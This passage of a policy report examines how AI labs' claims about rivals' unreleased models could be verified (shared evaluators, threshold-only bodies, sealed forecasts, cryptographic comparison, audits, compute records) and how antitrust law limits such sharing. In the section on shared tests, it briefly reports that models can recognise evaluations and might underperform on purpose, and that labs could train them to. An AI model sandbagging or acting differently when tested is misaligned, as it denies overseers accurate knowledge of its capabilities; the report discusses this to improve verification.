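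The cases show that serious errors can go in either direction, since American intelligence overestimated Germany's bomb project and underestimated the Soviet one within a few years. They are a weaker guide to the size of AI labs' errors. Germany and the Soviet Union hid their programmes behind wartime secrecy and closed borders, whereas AI labs sell their models to the public and hire each other's staff. Judging a rival's released products should therefore be easier for a lab than counting Soviet missiles was for the CIA, though judging the rival's unreleased models and plans may be no easier.

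## How a claim about a rival could be checked without exposing secrets

An outsider who wants to check what a lab believes about a rival's unreleased models needs facts that the rival wants to hide. Evaluators and cryptographers know several ways to answer a narrow question without publishing the facts behind it, but these work only if the question has a definite answer. The idea of "verifiable claims" in AI, meaning statements that people can test against evidence, comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors. The report is mainly about claims developers make about their own systems. A claim about a rival is harder to test because most of the evidence belongs to the rival.

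### Breaking the claim into parts

Anthropic's duty to delay in the lead scenario depends on the claim that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Evaluating that claim requires answering four factual questions and deciding what "soon" means.

| Part of the claim | A question with a definite answer | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results | Has any rival's model passed an agreed test of automated research? | Anyone with access to the models |
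| Internal models | Does a rival have a stronger model that no outsider has tested? | The rival |
| Computing capacity | Does a rival have enough chips to finish a training run of a given size by September? | The rival, its cloud providers and its chip suppliers |
| Planned training | Has a rival scheduled such a run? | The rival's managers |
| "Soon" | How many months count? | Whoever writes the rule |

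"Highly capable" also needs a fixed meaning. Anthropic ties the label to its threshold for automated research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". People who have studied the same company can disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its November assessment and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. A checker would need a substitute, such as a fixed test with a pass mark, and the substitute could be wrong. For example, a rival's model might fail the test and still double the pace of the rival's research.

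The number of months also depends on the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a rival needs ten months to reach the threshold at the old pace. If it has sped up as much as Anthropic, it needs about 5.3 months, with a range of 3.6 to 6.7. If a rule defines "soon" as within six months, the rival could fall inside or outside that limit. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so someone who counted only Anthropic's chips would have missed it.

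A checkable version of the claim might be: "On 1 March, no model at companies B, C or D passed test T, and none of the three will start a training run above size X before 1 September." This is narrower than the original claim because it doesn't cover a rival that steals a model, a rival that finds a much more efficient way to train one, or a training run that began in February.

### One evaluator and the same tests

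The most direct check is for one evaluator to test every lab's best model in the same way.

1. The labs and the evaluator agree on a date, a pass mark and a computing budget for each model. The evaluator keeps the questions secret.
2. Each lab gives the evaluator access to its most capable internal model, and an executive confirms in writing that the lab has nothing stronger.
3. The evaluator runs the tests on each lab's own machines, so the model weights stay where they are.
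4. The evaluator publishes a single sentence, such as "None of the four models passed."

The result proves that those four models did not pass on that date with that much effort. The evaluator's staff learn all the scores, while the labs and the public learn only the sentence. Even the sentence can reveal a lot. If it were "One of the four models passed", the lab that passed would know it was ahead of the other three, and each of the others would know it was behind another lab.

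METR did much of this in its pilot with four companies, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, and it let any company leave silently before approving the use of its private information. A silent exit could make the claim about competitors useless. If three weak labs stayed and the strongest one left, "none of the participants passed" would be true but badly misleading. The evaluator would have to name the participants at the start and report anyone who withdrew.

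METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. An evaluator can do that with a released model, but not with one that a company keeps to itself.

The tests can also fail. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If every lab's model passes an easy test, the evaluator can't tell which is ahead. Some models can also recognise a test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could do so about half the time. A model that knows it is being tested might hold back, and a lab could train one to do so.

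Passing a test is stronger evidence than failing one. A model that passes is almost certainly capable, provided it hasn't seen the answers, but a model that fails might be weak, might be holding back, or might have needed better software around it, as OpenAI's models did in some of Anthropic's tests in 2025. Anthropic claims that its competitors would all fail, which is the easier result to fake.

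Labs may also refuse to share an evaluator. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A shared evaluator would then have to investigate labs one at a time. METR's investigation of Anthropic's acceleration took 11 weeks, so four like it would take 44. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October 2026, so a result from August could have been two models out of date by November. A narrower set of tests would be quicker. METR's pilot with four companies assessed a single month.

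### A body that answers only yes or no

Alternatively, a neutral body could collect private reports from the labs and answer only questions about thresholds. Each lab would report its best internal test score, the models it was training and the chips it had available. The body would check a sample of the reports against the labs' records. On a fixed day, it would give every lab the same answer to a question chosen in advance, such as "Is any competitor within six months of passing test T?"

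The answer proves only what the reports support. It doesn't reveal any competitor's score, and a "yes" doesn't identify the company, because the question is about "any" competitor. A "no" reveals more because it applies to every competitor.

The main leak comes from asking too many questions. Suppose two labs are five and a half months apart, and the lab in front knows only that the gap is between zero and eight months. It asks three questions:

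| Question | Answer | What the lab now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap more than four months? | Yes | Four to eight months |
| Is it more than six months? | No | Four to six months |
| Is it more than five months? | Yes | Five to six months |

Each answer halves the range, so three questions would narrow it from eight months to one, and two more would narrow it to about a week. The body would therefore have to limit the number of questions and fix the thresholds before anyone knew the answers. It would also have to apply the limit to all the labs combined, because two labs could ask different questions and share the answers.

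Even if the body answers only one question, it reveals more by answering it repeatedly. If the answer to "Is the gap more than six months?" changes from yes to no in May, both labs learn that the gap was then about six months. Answering twice a year would make the date of the change much less precise, but the labs would have to rely on older answers.

States have accepted this kind of limit before. The Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but it fixes the resolution of the sensors in advance and lets the observed country inspect the aircraft before takeoff (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). A threshold-only body would reveal even less, giving only a single yes or no.

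A yes-or-no answer would hide doubt as well as secrets. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. A body checking such claims could allow for this by answering "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and by stating beforehand how sure it must be to answer "yes" or "no". The body would still be a tempting target for spies because it would hold every lab's reports.

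No such body exists for AI labs. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body. The talks followed an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The proposed body would test models before deployment, so it would need a wider mandate to ask about models still in training.

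### A sealed forecast

A lab can also commit to a judgment now and reveal it later. In March, for example, it writes, "There is a 70% chance that a competitor's model will pass test T by 30 September." It adds a long random string and runs the whole text through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint, and an independent service records the date. In October the lab publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint, and if the lab has changed 70% to 40%, the result won't match the one published in March.

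The random string prevents guessing. There are only 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100, so without it a rival could fingerprint all 101 versions of the sentence and see which one matched. The basic idea of committing to a claim before revealing it is older than computers. In the 1670s Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution about two years later.

Once the result is known, anyone can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the lab gave a 70% chance that a competitor would pass by 30 September and none does, its score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If one does, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a lab that always says 50% gets 0.25.

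A single score of 0.49 doesn't show that the lab was careless, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. A lab whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Scoring gives the lab a small reason to be honest. Suppose its analysts think the chance is 40%, but its managers seal 70% because they want an excuse to release early. Their expected score is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 they would expect from sealing 40%. That 0.09 difference is unlikely to deter a company that could earn billions by releasing five months earlier, unless its board or a regulator takes the record seriously.

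A sealed forecast proves that the lab wrote a particular statement by a particular date, but not that anyone believed it or used it in a decision. Until the lab opens it, the forecast reveals almost nothing, but it also doesn't protect the public from a bad decision made in the meantime.

The lab could cheat by sealing forecasts of 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% and opening only the most accurate one. To stop this, a registrar would have to number the forecasts, accept one per question and give any unopened forecast a score of 1. Someone must also be able to tell whether the event happened. If a competitor passes the test with an internal model and tells nobody, the public will score the forecast wrongly. The lab could forecast a public event instead, such as a release, or rely on an evaluator with access to the competitor.

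### Comparing two numbers without showing them

Two labs can use cryptography to find out which is ahead without revealing to each other, or anyone else, how far they have got. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer but won't reveal their wealth.

Suppose an agreed test has eight levels. Lab A has reached level 6 and Lab B has reached level 4.

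1. Lab A prepares eight locked boxes, numbered 1 to 8. In each box it puts the answer to the question "Is Lab A's level at least this number?" Boxes 1 to 6 contain "yes", and boxes 7 and 8 contain "no".
2. Lab B opens only box 4, the one that matches its own level, and finds "yes".
3. Lab B announces the answer. Both labs now know that Lab A is level with Lab B or ahead of it.

The boxes stand for a technique called oblivious transfer, which stops Lab A from learning which box Lab B opened and stops Lab B from looking in the others. To test for a significant lead, Lab A could instead write "yes" only in boxes at least two levels below its own.

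Each lab still learns more than the answer, because it can combine the answer with its own level. Lab B knows that Lab A is at level 4 or higher, and Lab A knows that Lab B is at level 6 or lower. If Lab B had been at level 8 and received a "yes", it would have known that Lab A was at exactly 8.

Repeating the comparison can expose secrets, as can asking a neutral body too many questions. Lab B could pretend to be at level 5, use the answer to choose another level to try, and find Lab A's exact level in three runs. Lab B could also lie in the last step. More elaborate protocols give both sides the answer directly and detect a party that breaks the rules of the calculation, but they require more computation.

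Danish farmers used a related method in 2008 to set a price for sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids. No frontier lab is known to have used such a method to compare its progress with a rival's.

### False inputs

Both labs could follow such a protocol perfectly and still get a wrong answer. If Lab B enters 2 when its best internal model is at level 4, the protocol will correctly compare 6 with 2. The cryptography guarantees that the calculation used the numbers the labs supplied, but it can't detect the lie, because 2 is a valid number and doesn't reveal the better model. Neutral bodies have the same problem if a lab files a false report.

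Rivals would have reasons to understate or overstate their progress. Under a duty like Anthropic's, the leader waits while a rival seems far behind, so the rival gains by understating. A rival that is raising money may prefer to overstate. Understating is easier because the rival can submit an older model.

#### Proving which model took the test

One safeguard is to prove that a score came from a particular model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic developed with academic and industry partners. The lab first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. FlashProve then proves, without revealing the weights, that the committed model generated a given reply.

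The prototype handles about 110 tokens, or pieces of words, per second on a single advanced chip. Proving a test of 1,000 answers, each 1,024 tokens long, would take about 2.6 hours. Checking the proofs one after another, at 17 seconds each, would take nearly five hours. That is practical for a test, but the overhead of about 72 times per chip would make the method impractical to use for all of a lab's customers.

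FlashProve's developers tried it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. They don't guarantee that their paper, formally checked protocol and running code all match. More importantly for claims about rivals, a lab could commit to its second-best model and produce a valid proof of that model's score.

#### Audits

Finding a hidden model requires a search, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels.

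| Level | Typical work | Can it reveal an undisclosed training run? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks of testing one system, with limited private information | No | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of work, with internal documents and staff interviews | No | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years of continuous access to all models and computing records | Major runs, if the computing records are adequate | Several million dollars a year |
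| 4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of current practice and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, with interviews and internal data, look more like level 2 than level 3. So the audits available in December 2026 can check what a rival says about the models it discloses, but can't rule out undisclosed ones.

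Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors could handle secrets by using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers. A clean team reads the other side's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The same arrangement might let one team examine two labs. If a lab refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

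#### Computing records

A large training run uses many chips for a long time, so records of chip use could expose a hidden model. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the records could work. Each company would log every computing job in a database, including the type of work, chips, hours, model and data. Auditors would check the entries, and the company would publish only totals. This would hide how a model is made but reveal something about the company's strategy, because a rival could see research's share of computing rise from one report to the next.

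Dean and Larsen say that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with 200,000 chips could hide the work of 12,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months, so the hidden work could still be a substantial training run. But the company would have to compete with the rest of the industry using a small part of its own resources.

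A company can also leave a whole data centre out of its records. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two tasks: checking that declared computing was used as claimed, and checking that no large undeclared computing exists. They describe six layers of evidence, any of which could eventually provide a check on its own:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
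- sensors such as power meters, which show whether the declared work adds up to the energy used
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology, but they depend on insiders who are willing to talk or can't lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats the location of chips, the absence of a large training run and the authenticity of test results as separate things to verify, so a lab could pass one check and fail another.

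These proposals were mostly meant for governments, which can inspect a site or punish a false report. Labs that checked each other voluntarily could do neither. But Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between geopolitical rivals, so American and Chinese researchers might be able to develop the tools together even if their companies share nothing else.

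### Commitments, acts and motives

An auditor can use these methods to verify what a rival promised and whether it kept the promise, if the promise has a date and a measurable limit, such as "We won't start a training run above size X before 1 September." A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check. None of these methods can verify why a rival does something.

Anthropic decided to delay pre-training until January, and an auditor with complete computing records could confirm that the run hadn't started. But the records would look the same whether Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards, protecting its reputation or still preparing its data. Emails and interviews might show what executives told each other, but executives can approve the same delay for different reasons.

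Auditors could also confirm a change in how a lab uses its chips. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. A promise to stop training altogether may be easier to verify than a promise to train less. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that, after a full stop, checkers could focus on whether the monitored chips were running only permitted models. A limit on training is arguably harder to verify technically, but it lets some training continue.

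A lab that is keeping a promise now may still break it later, and notice periods would help with this. If every lab agreed to give auditors 90 days' notice before a training run above a certain size, and auditors could detect a run without notice, then the absence of a notice would mean that no new run would start for 90 days. Auditors could then partly check a claim that a rival would start such a run "soon" without guessing what its executives wanted.

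A lab can sometimes turn a suspicion about a rival's motives into a forecast of what the rival will do. It could seal a 60% forecast that the rival will bring its release forward if the lab pauses until August, rather than writing that the rival "would exploit a pause". The public can score the forecast later only if the lab does pause.

### What is ready to use

| Method | Status in December 2026 | What it still lacks for claims about rivals |
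|---|---|---|
| Same tests at several labs | Used, in METR's pilot with four companies | Agreement to compare the results, and proof that no lab hid a stronger model |
| Threshold-only body | On paper | An institution that labs trust, and a way to check their reports |
| Sealed forecast | The tools are in everyday use, but their use for rivals is on paper | A registrar, and a way to establish what happened |
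| Cryptographic comparison | Used in other fields, on paper for AI labs | Inputs that someone has verified |
| Proof of which model replied | Prototype | Tests on frontier models, and proof that the model is the lab's best |
| Audited computing records | On paper as a shared regime | Common rules, and auditors who can find undeclared chips |
| Chip features and external monitors | Some chip security features are in use, but most of the monitoring is unbuilt | Resistance to tampering |

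Secure environments for testing are also at the prototype stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The technical tools for verifying a pause in training weren't ready to deploy as of 1 December, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) by David (in Somerville), who describes himself as a non-expert.

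Labs could start sealing forecasts immediately, because they don't need a rival's permission. They could also let METR repeat its pilot, tentatively planned for late 2026, and publish whether any participant's model had passed a given test. Neither step would reveal a model that a rival was determined to hide, so labs would still lack a reliable way to obtain the "clear evidence" that Anthropic's policy requires.

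## What competition law allows labs to share

Asking a rival directly is the quickest way for a lab to find out how far behind that rival is, but competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) makes that conversation risky. The law is much less of an obstacle to a lab that forms or publishes its own opinion of a competitor.

### Why authorities care when rivals exchange plans

Companies can weaken competition by sharing information, even if they don't agree on anything. Suppose Lab A charges $10 for a unit of usage and plans to cut the price to $8 in June, when it expects Lab B to release a better model. Lab B then tells Lab A that its model won't be ready until September, so Lab A keeps its price at $10 for three more months. If customers buy 50 million units a month, they pay $300 million more over that period. Lab A could also use the news to put off a release or spend less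 on its next model.

Supporters of sharing rival assessments for the sake of safety hope that a lab that learns it is well ahead will spend another five months on its safeguards. A competition authority might instead see a company that learned a rival's schedule and then released its product five months late. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, rather than at the intention behind it.

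The legal risk depends heavily on how the information reaches the lab.

| Route | Example | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's own estimate | Analysts infer from benchmarks that a rival is three months behind | Lawful, because the lab has agreed nothing with anyone |
| Direct exchange | Two labs tell each other their release dates | The riskiest route |
| Public announcement | A lab publishes its estimate, or says it will delay its own model | Usually lawful, but riskier if it invites rivals to respond |
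| Exchange through a third party | An evaluator passes one lab's schedule to another | Courts may treat it like a direct exchange |

A public announcement becomes riskier when it contains an offer. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Unlike an unconditional delay, which requires nothing of competitors, this could look like a proposal to them. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. On a call with stock analysts that his only competitor could also hear, Valassis's chief executive had outlined terms for ending a price war.

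### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In United States v. Container Corporation (1969), the Supreme Court applied it to 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the south-eastern United States. When one company asked a rival for the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, the rival would provide it and expect the same in return. The companies had not agreed on what to charge, and prices were drifting down. The Court still found a violation, because the exchanges stabilised prices in a market with few dominant sellers and interchangeable products.

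The Supreme Court said in 1978 that exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, so judges have to weigh the harm against the benefits. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), an employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of sharing detailed salary data, with a consultant's help, to hold down pay. A federal appeals court let the case proceed even though she hadn't alleged an agreement to fix salaries. It found an exchange more suspicious if the market was susceptible to coordination and the data were current, specific and not public.

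A lab's release schedule fits that description closely because it is secret, specific, about the future, and held by one of a few leading companies. Labs could reply that their models are less interchangeable than cardboard boxes and that customers gain from safer products. A court would consider both arguments, but perhaps only after years of litigation.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Representatives of five Dutch mobile operators met in June 2001 and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held in T-Mobile Netherlands (2009) that a single meeting could be enough for a violation. Authorities can presume that a company used what it heard if it stayed in the market, and they don't have to show that consumers paid more.

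The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines apply the same reasoning to information that flows only one way or through an intermediary. They treat some exchanges as especially serious, including those about a company's intended commercial strategy and about future product features that matter to consumers. An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if it produces benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

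Exchanges about safeguards can also break the law. According to Clubic, the Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they cooperated on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs could break the law in the same way if they learned that none of them screened a certain kind of request and agreed to keep it that way. Roger Alford, a former official in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), similarly warned that a joint decision not to deploy safety measures could expose labs to claims that they had fixed the quality of their products.

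### American guidance since 2024

In December 2024, the FTC and DOJ withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. According to Mondaq, the agencies said the guidelines were no longer reliable, partly because they didn't address newer technologies such as algorithmic pricing. The agencies told businesses to review the statutes and case law instead, according to the American Action Forum.

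The FTC and DOJ (2026) asked for comments in February on possible new guidelines and acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows contributors still debating in mid-November whether AI companies needed clearer guidance.

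The most relevant remaining guidance is a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity. The agencies wrote that companies could share technical information about threats, such as attack signatures, with little antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this doesn't necessarily settle questions about model capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. Unlike a warning about a jailbreak, an estimate that a rival is three months behind does not fit the 2014 statement well.

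Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that in September the DOJ was considering updating antitrust rules for AI. Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust work, said any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. A lab can also describe a specific plan to the DOJ and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

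Private parties can still sue despite guidance or a letter, though a court may find either persuasive. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. The uncertainty also affects ordinary safety work. Just Security reports that the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at other labs about security.

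### Three examples

Suppose Lab A tells Lab B that it expects to release its next model in June, and Lab B replies that its own will come out in September. Both say they want to plan their safety testing. In the EU, the conversation alone could be illegal, even if neither lab changed its date. In the United States, a plaintiff would normally have to show that the exchange harmed competition. If Lab A also promised to wait until September, the legal risk would be much greater, because the two labs would have agreed to limit output.

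David Lawrence, a former policy director of the DOJ's antitrust division, takes a more favourable view of such promises. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as "ancillary restraints", which are limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. The argument is stronger for labs that are jointly fixing a dangerous flaw and need to hold their models back until they finish than for two executives who merely compare release dates, because the executives have no joint project.

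In the second example, an evaluator tests four labs' released models and publishes the finding that three resist a common jailbreak. The risk is low because customers learn the result at the same time as competitors, and it concerns existing products rather than plans. The labs could create a problem later by using the test to exclude others, for example by jointly refusing to work with any developer that hadn't passed. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can meet it.

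In the third, an evaluator working at two labs tells Lab A that Lab B is eight months behind. If both labs supplied data knowing that the evaluator would pass on comparisons, a court could treat this as a "hub-and-spoke" exchange, with the evaluator as the hub. In Todd, using a consultant did not make the exchange legally safe. According to The Legal 500, another federal appeals court revived claims about shared pricing software in 2026, emphasising allegations that the software used nonpublic data.

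If Lab B knew nothing about the disclosure, an agreement between the labs would be harder to prove, but the evaluator would probably have broken its contract with Lab B. In Europe, the evaluator could also be liable under competition law. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped run cartels in markets where it sold nothing.

### Why the usual safeguards fit labs badly

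Lawyers commonly recommend four safeguards for information exchanges between competitors. Each reduces the risk of breaching competition law, but most also make the exchange less useful for checking a claim about a rival.

| Safeguard | How it protects competition | What it costs verification |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Hides each company's figures in a total or average | Nobody can tell which lab is close |
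| Delay | Makes the figures less useful for planning | The gap between labs may have changed |
| Independent handling | Keeps raw data away from competitors | Labs must trust the intermediary's answer |
| A stated safety purpose | Explains why the exchange is needed and limits its scope | Little, though it may exclude useful commercial evidence |

Aggregation does little to hide each lab's data when there are so few companies. Suppose three labs report how many months remain before their next major release, and an evaluator publishes the average, which is five. Lab A has three months left, so it knows that the other two labs' figures add up to twelve. If Lab B has publicly promised a release in four months, Lab A can work out that Lab C has eight months left.

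Under a 1996 policy on health care, which they withdrew in 2023, the American antitrust agencies normally considered a survey of prices or wages safe if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to draw on at least five companies, none of which contributed more than 25% of it. An average across four leading labs would not meet the five-company minimum. Data more than three months old would also be of limited use, because one lab is often only a few months ahead of another.

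A stated purpose helps only if the labs stick to it. Mondaq warns that a safety rationale doesn't automatically excuse a restriction on competition, and recommends that companies define their project narrowly and keep making their own decisions.

Independent handling is the most promising of the four, especially if the intermediary answers only narrow threshold questions. But the answer Anthropic needs for its lead scenario would also interest a sales manager deciding whether to cut prices. Even an instruction to delay would reveal that no competitor was close. Anthropic could share the answer only with its Board and a few safety staff. Since it can pause for other reasons, its sales staff couldn't be sure what a delay meant.

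Reporting to a government avoids much of this difficulty. A lab that sends its own assessment to a technical institute exchanges no information with competitors unless the institute passes it on.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI labs already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had worked with their experts and lawyers for about a year to define the agreement's scope.

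The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information members can share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison training data. The second is threats, including details of people who try to break into or manipulate models. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists examples related to chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. It also reports that members have exchanged jailbreak repositories and safety protocols.

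The agreement doesn't appear to cover assessments of rivals, because none of its published categories mentions release dates, training plans, members' opinions of each other or the gaps between them. The closest category is capabilities of concern. If Anthropic told the other members that an internal model had become dangerously autonomous, they might infer that they were behind. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* used the broader phrase "capability advances", which could include more. The exact limits are hard to establish because the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

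Even under a broader agreement, the Frontier Model Forum couldn't establish that "no other competitor" will soon have a highly capable model, because xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members. In May, the Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

### The proposed exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Representative Bob Latta had already offered a version in June as an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced another on 23 July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

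Under the U.S. Senate bill, companies could exchange information in good faith about listed AI security risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harms. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first gave the DOJ written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. Reducing the risk would have to be their "exclusive purpose", meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of their action could serve any other purpose. A company that was sued would have to prove this.

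The bill would protect some exchanges of rival assessments. Two labs could probably tell each other how close they were to automating AI research if they did so only to manage the danger. The information-sharing clause excludes prices and costs but doesn't mention release dates. Each lab would need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned, which would be difficult if the same executives made both safety and sales decisions.

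Senator Adam Schiff's office says in its bill summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on threat assessments. The bill would give American labs firmer legal ground for sharing what they know about Chinese competitors. The risks it lists include AI development by certain foreign states, or companies they control, that significantly threatens national security, including through concealed projects.

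The public might learn little about a coordinated delay, because the DOJ would have to withhold companies' notices of it and the bill doesn't require the companies to publish them. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase overall security risks, which would require judging whether less careful rivals would take advantage of it. The exemption wouldn't apply to EU law.

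Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, said in an interview that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for the safety talks OpenAI had been holding with Anthropic and Google.

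Lehane's view and Amodei's request are easier to reconcile if they concern different conversations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the talks as focused on safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Existing law probably allows labs to exchange jailbreaks, but it is much less clear that it allows them to exchange the schedules they would need to slow down together.

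Congress doesn't appear to have granted any antitrust exemption by 1 December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the end of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and it is unclear whether the provision was still in it. Even the existing law on sharing cyber threat information was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

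### The FTC's inquiry

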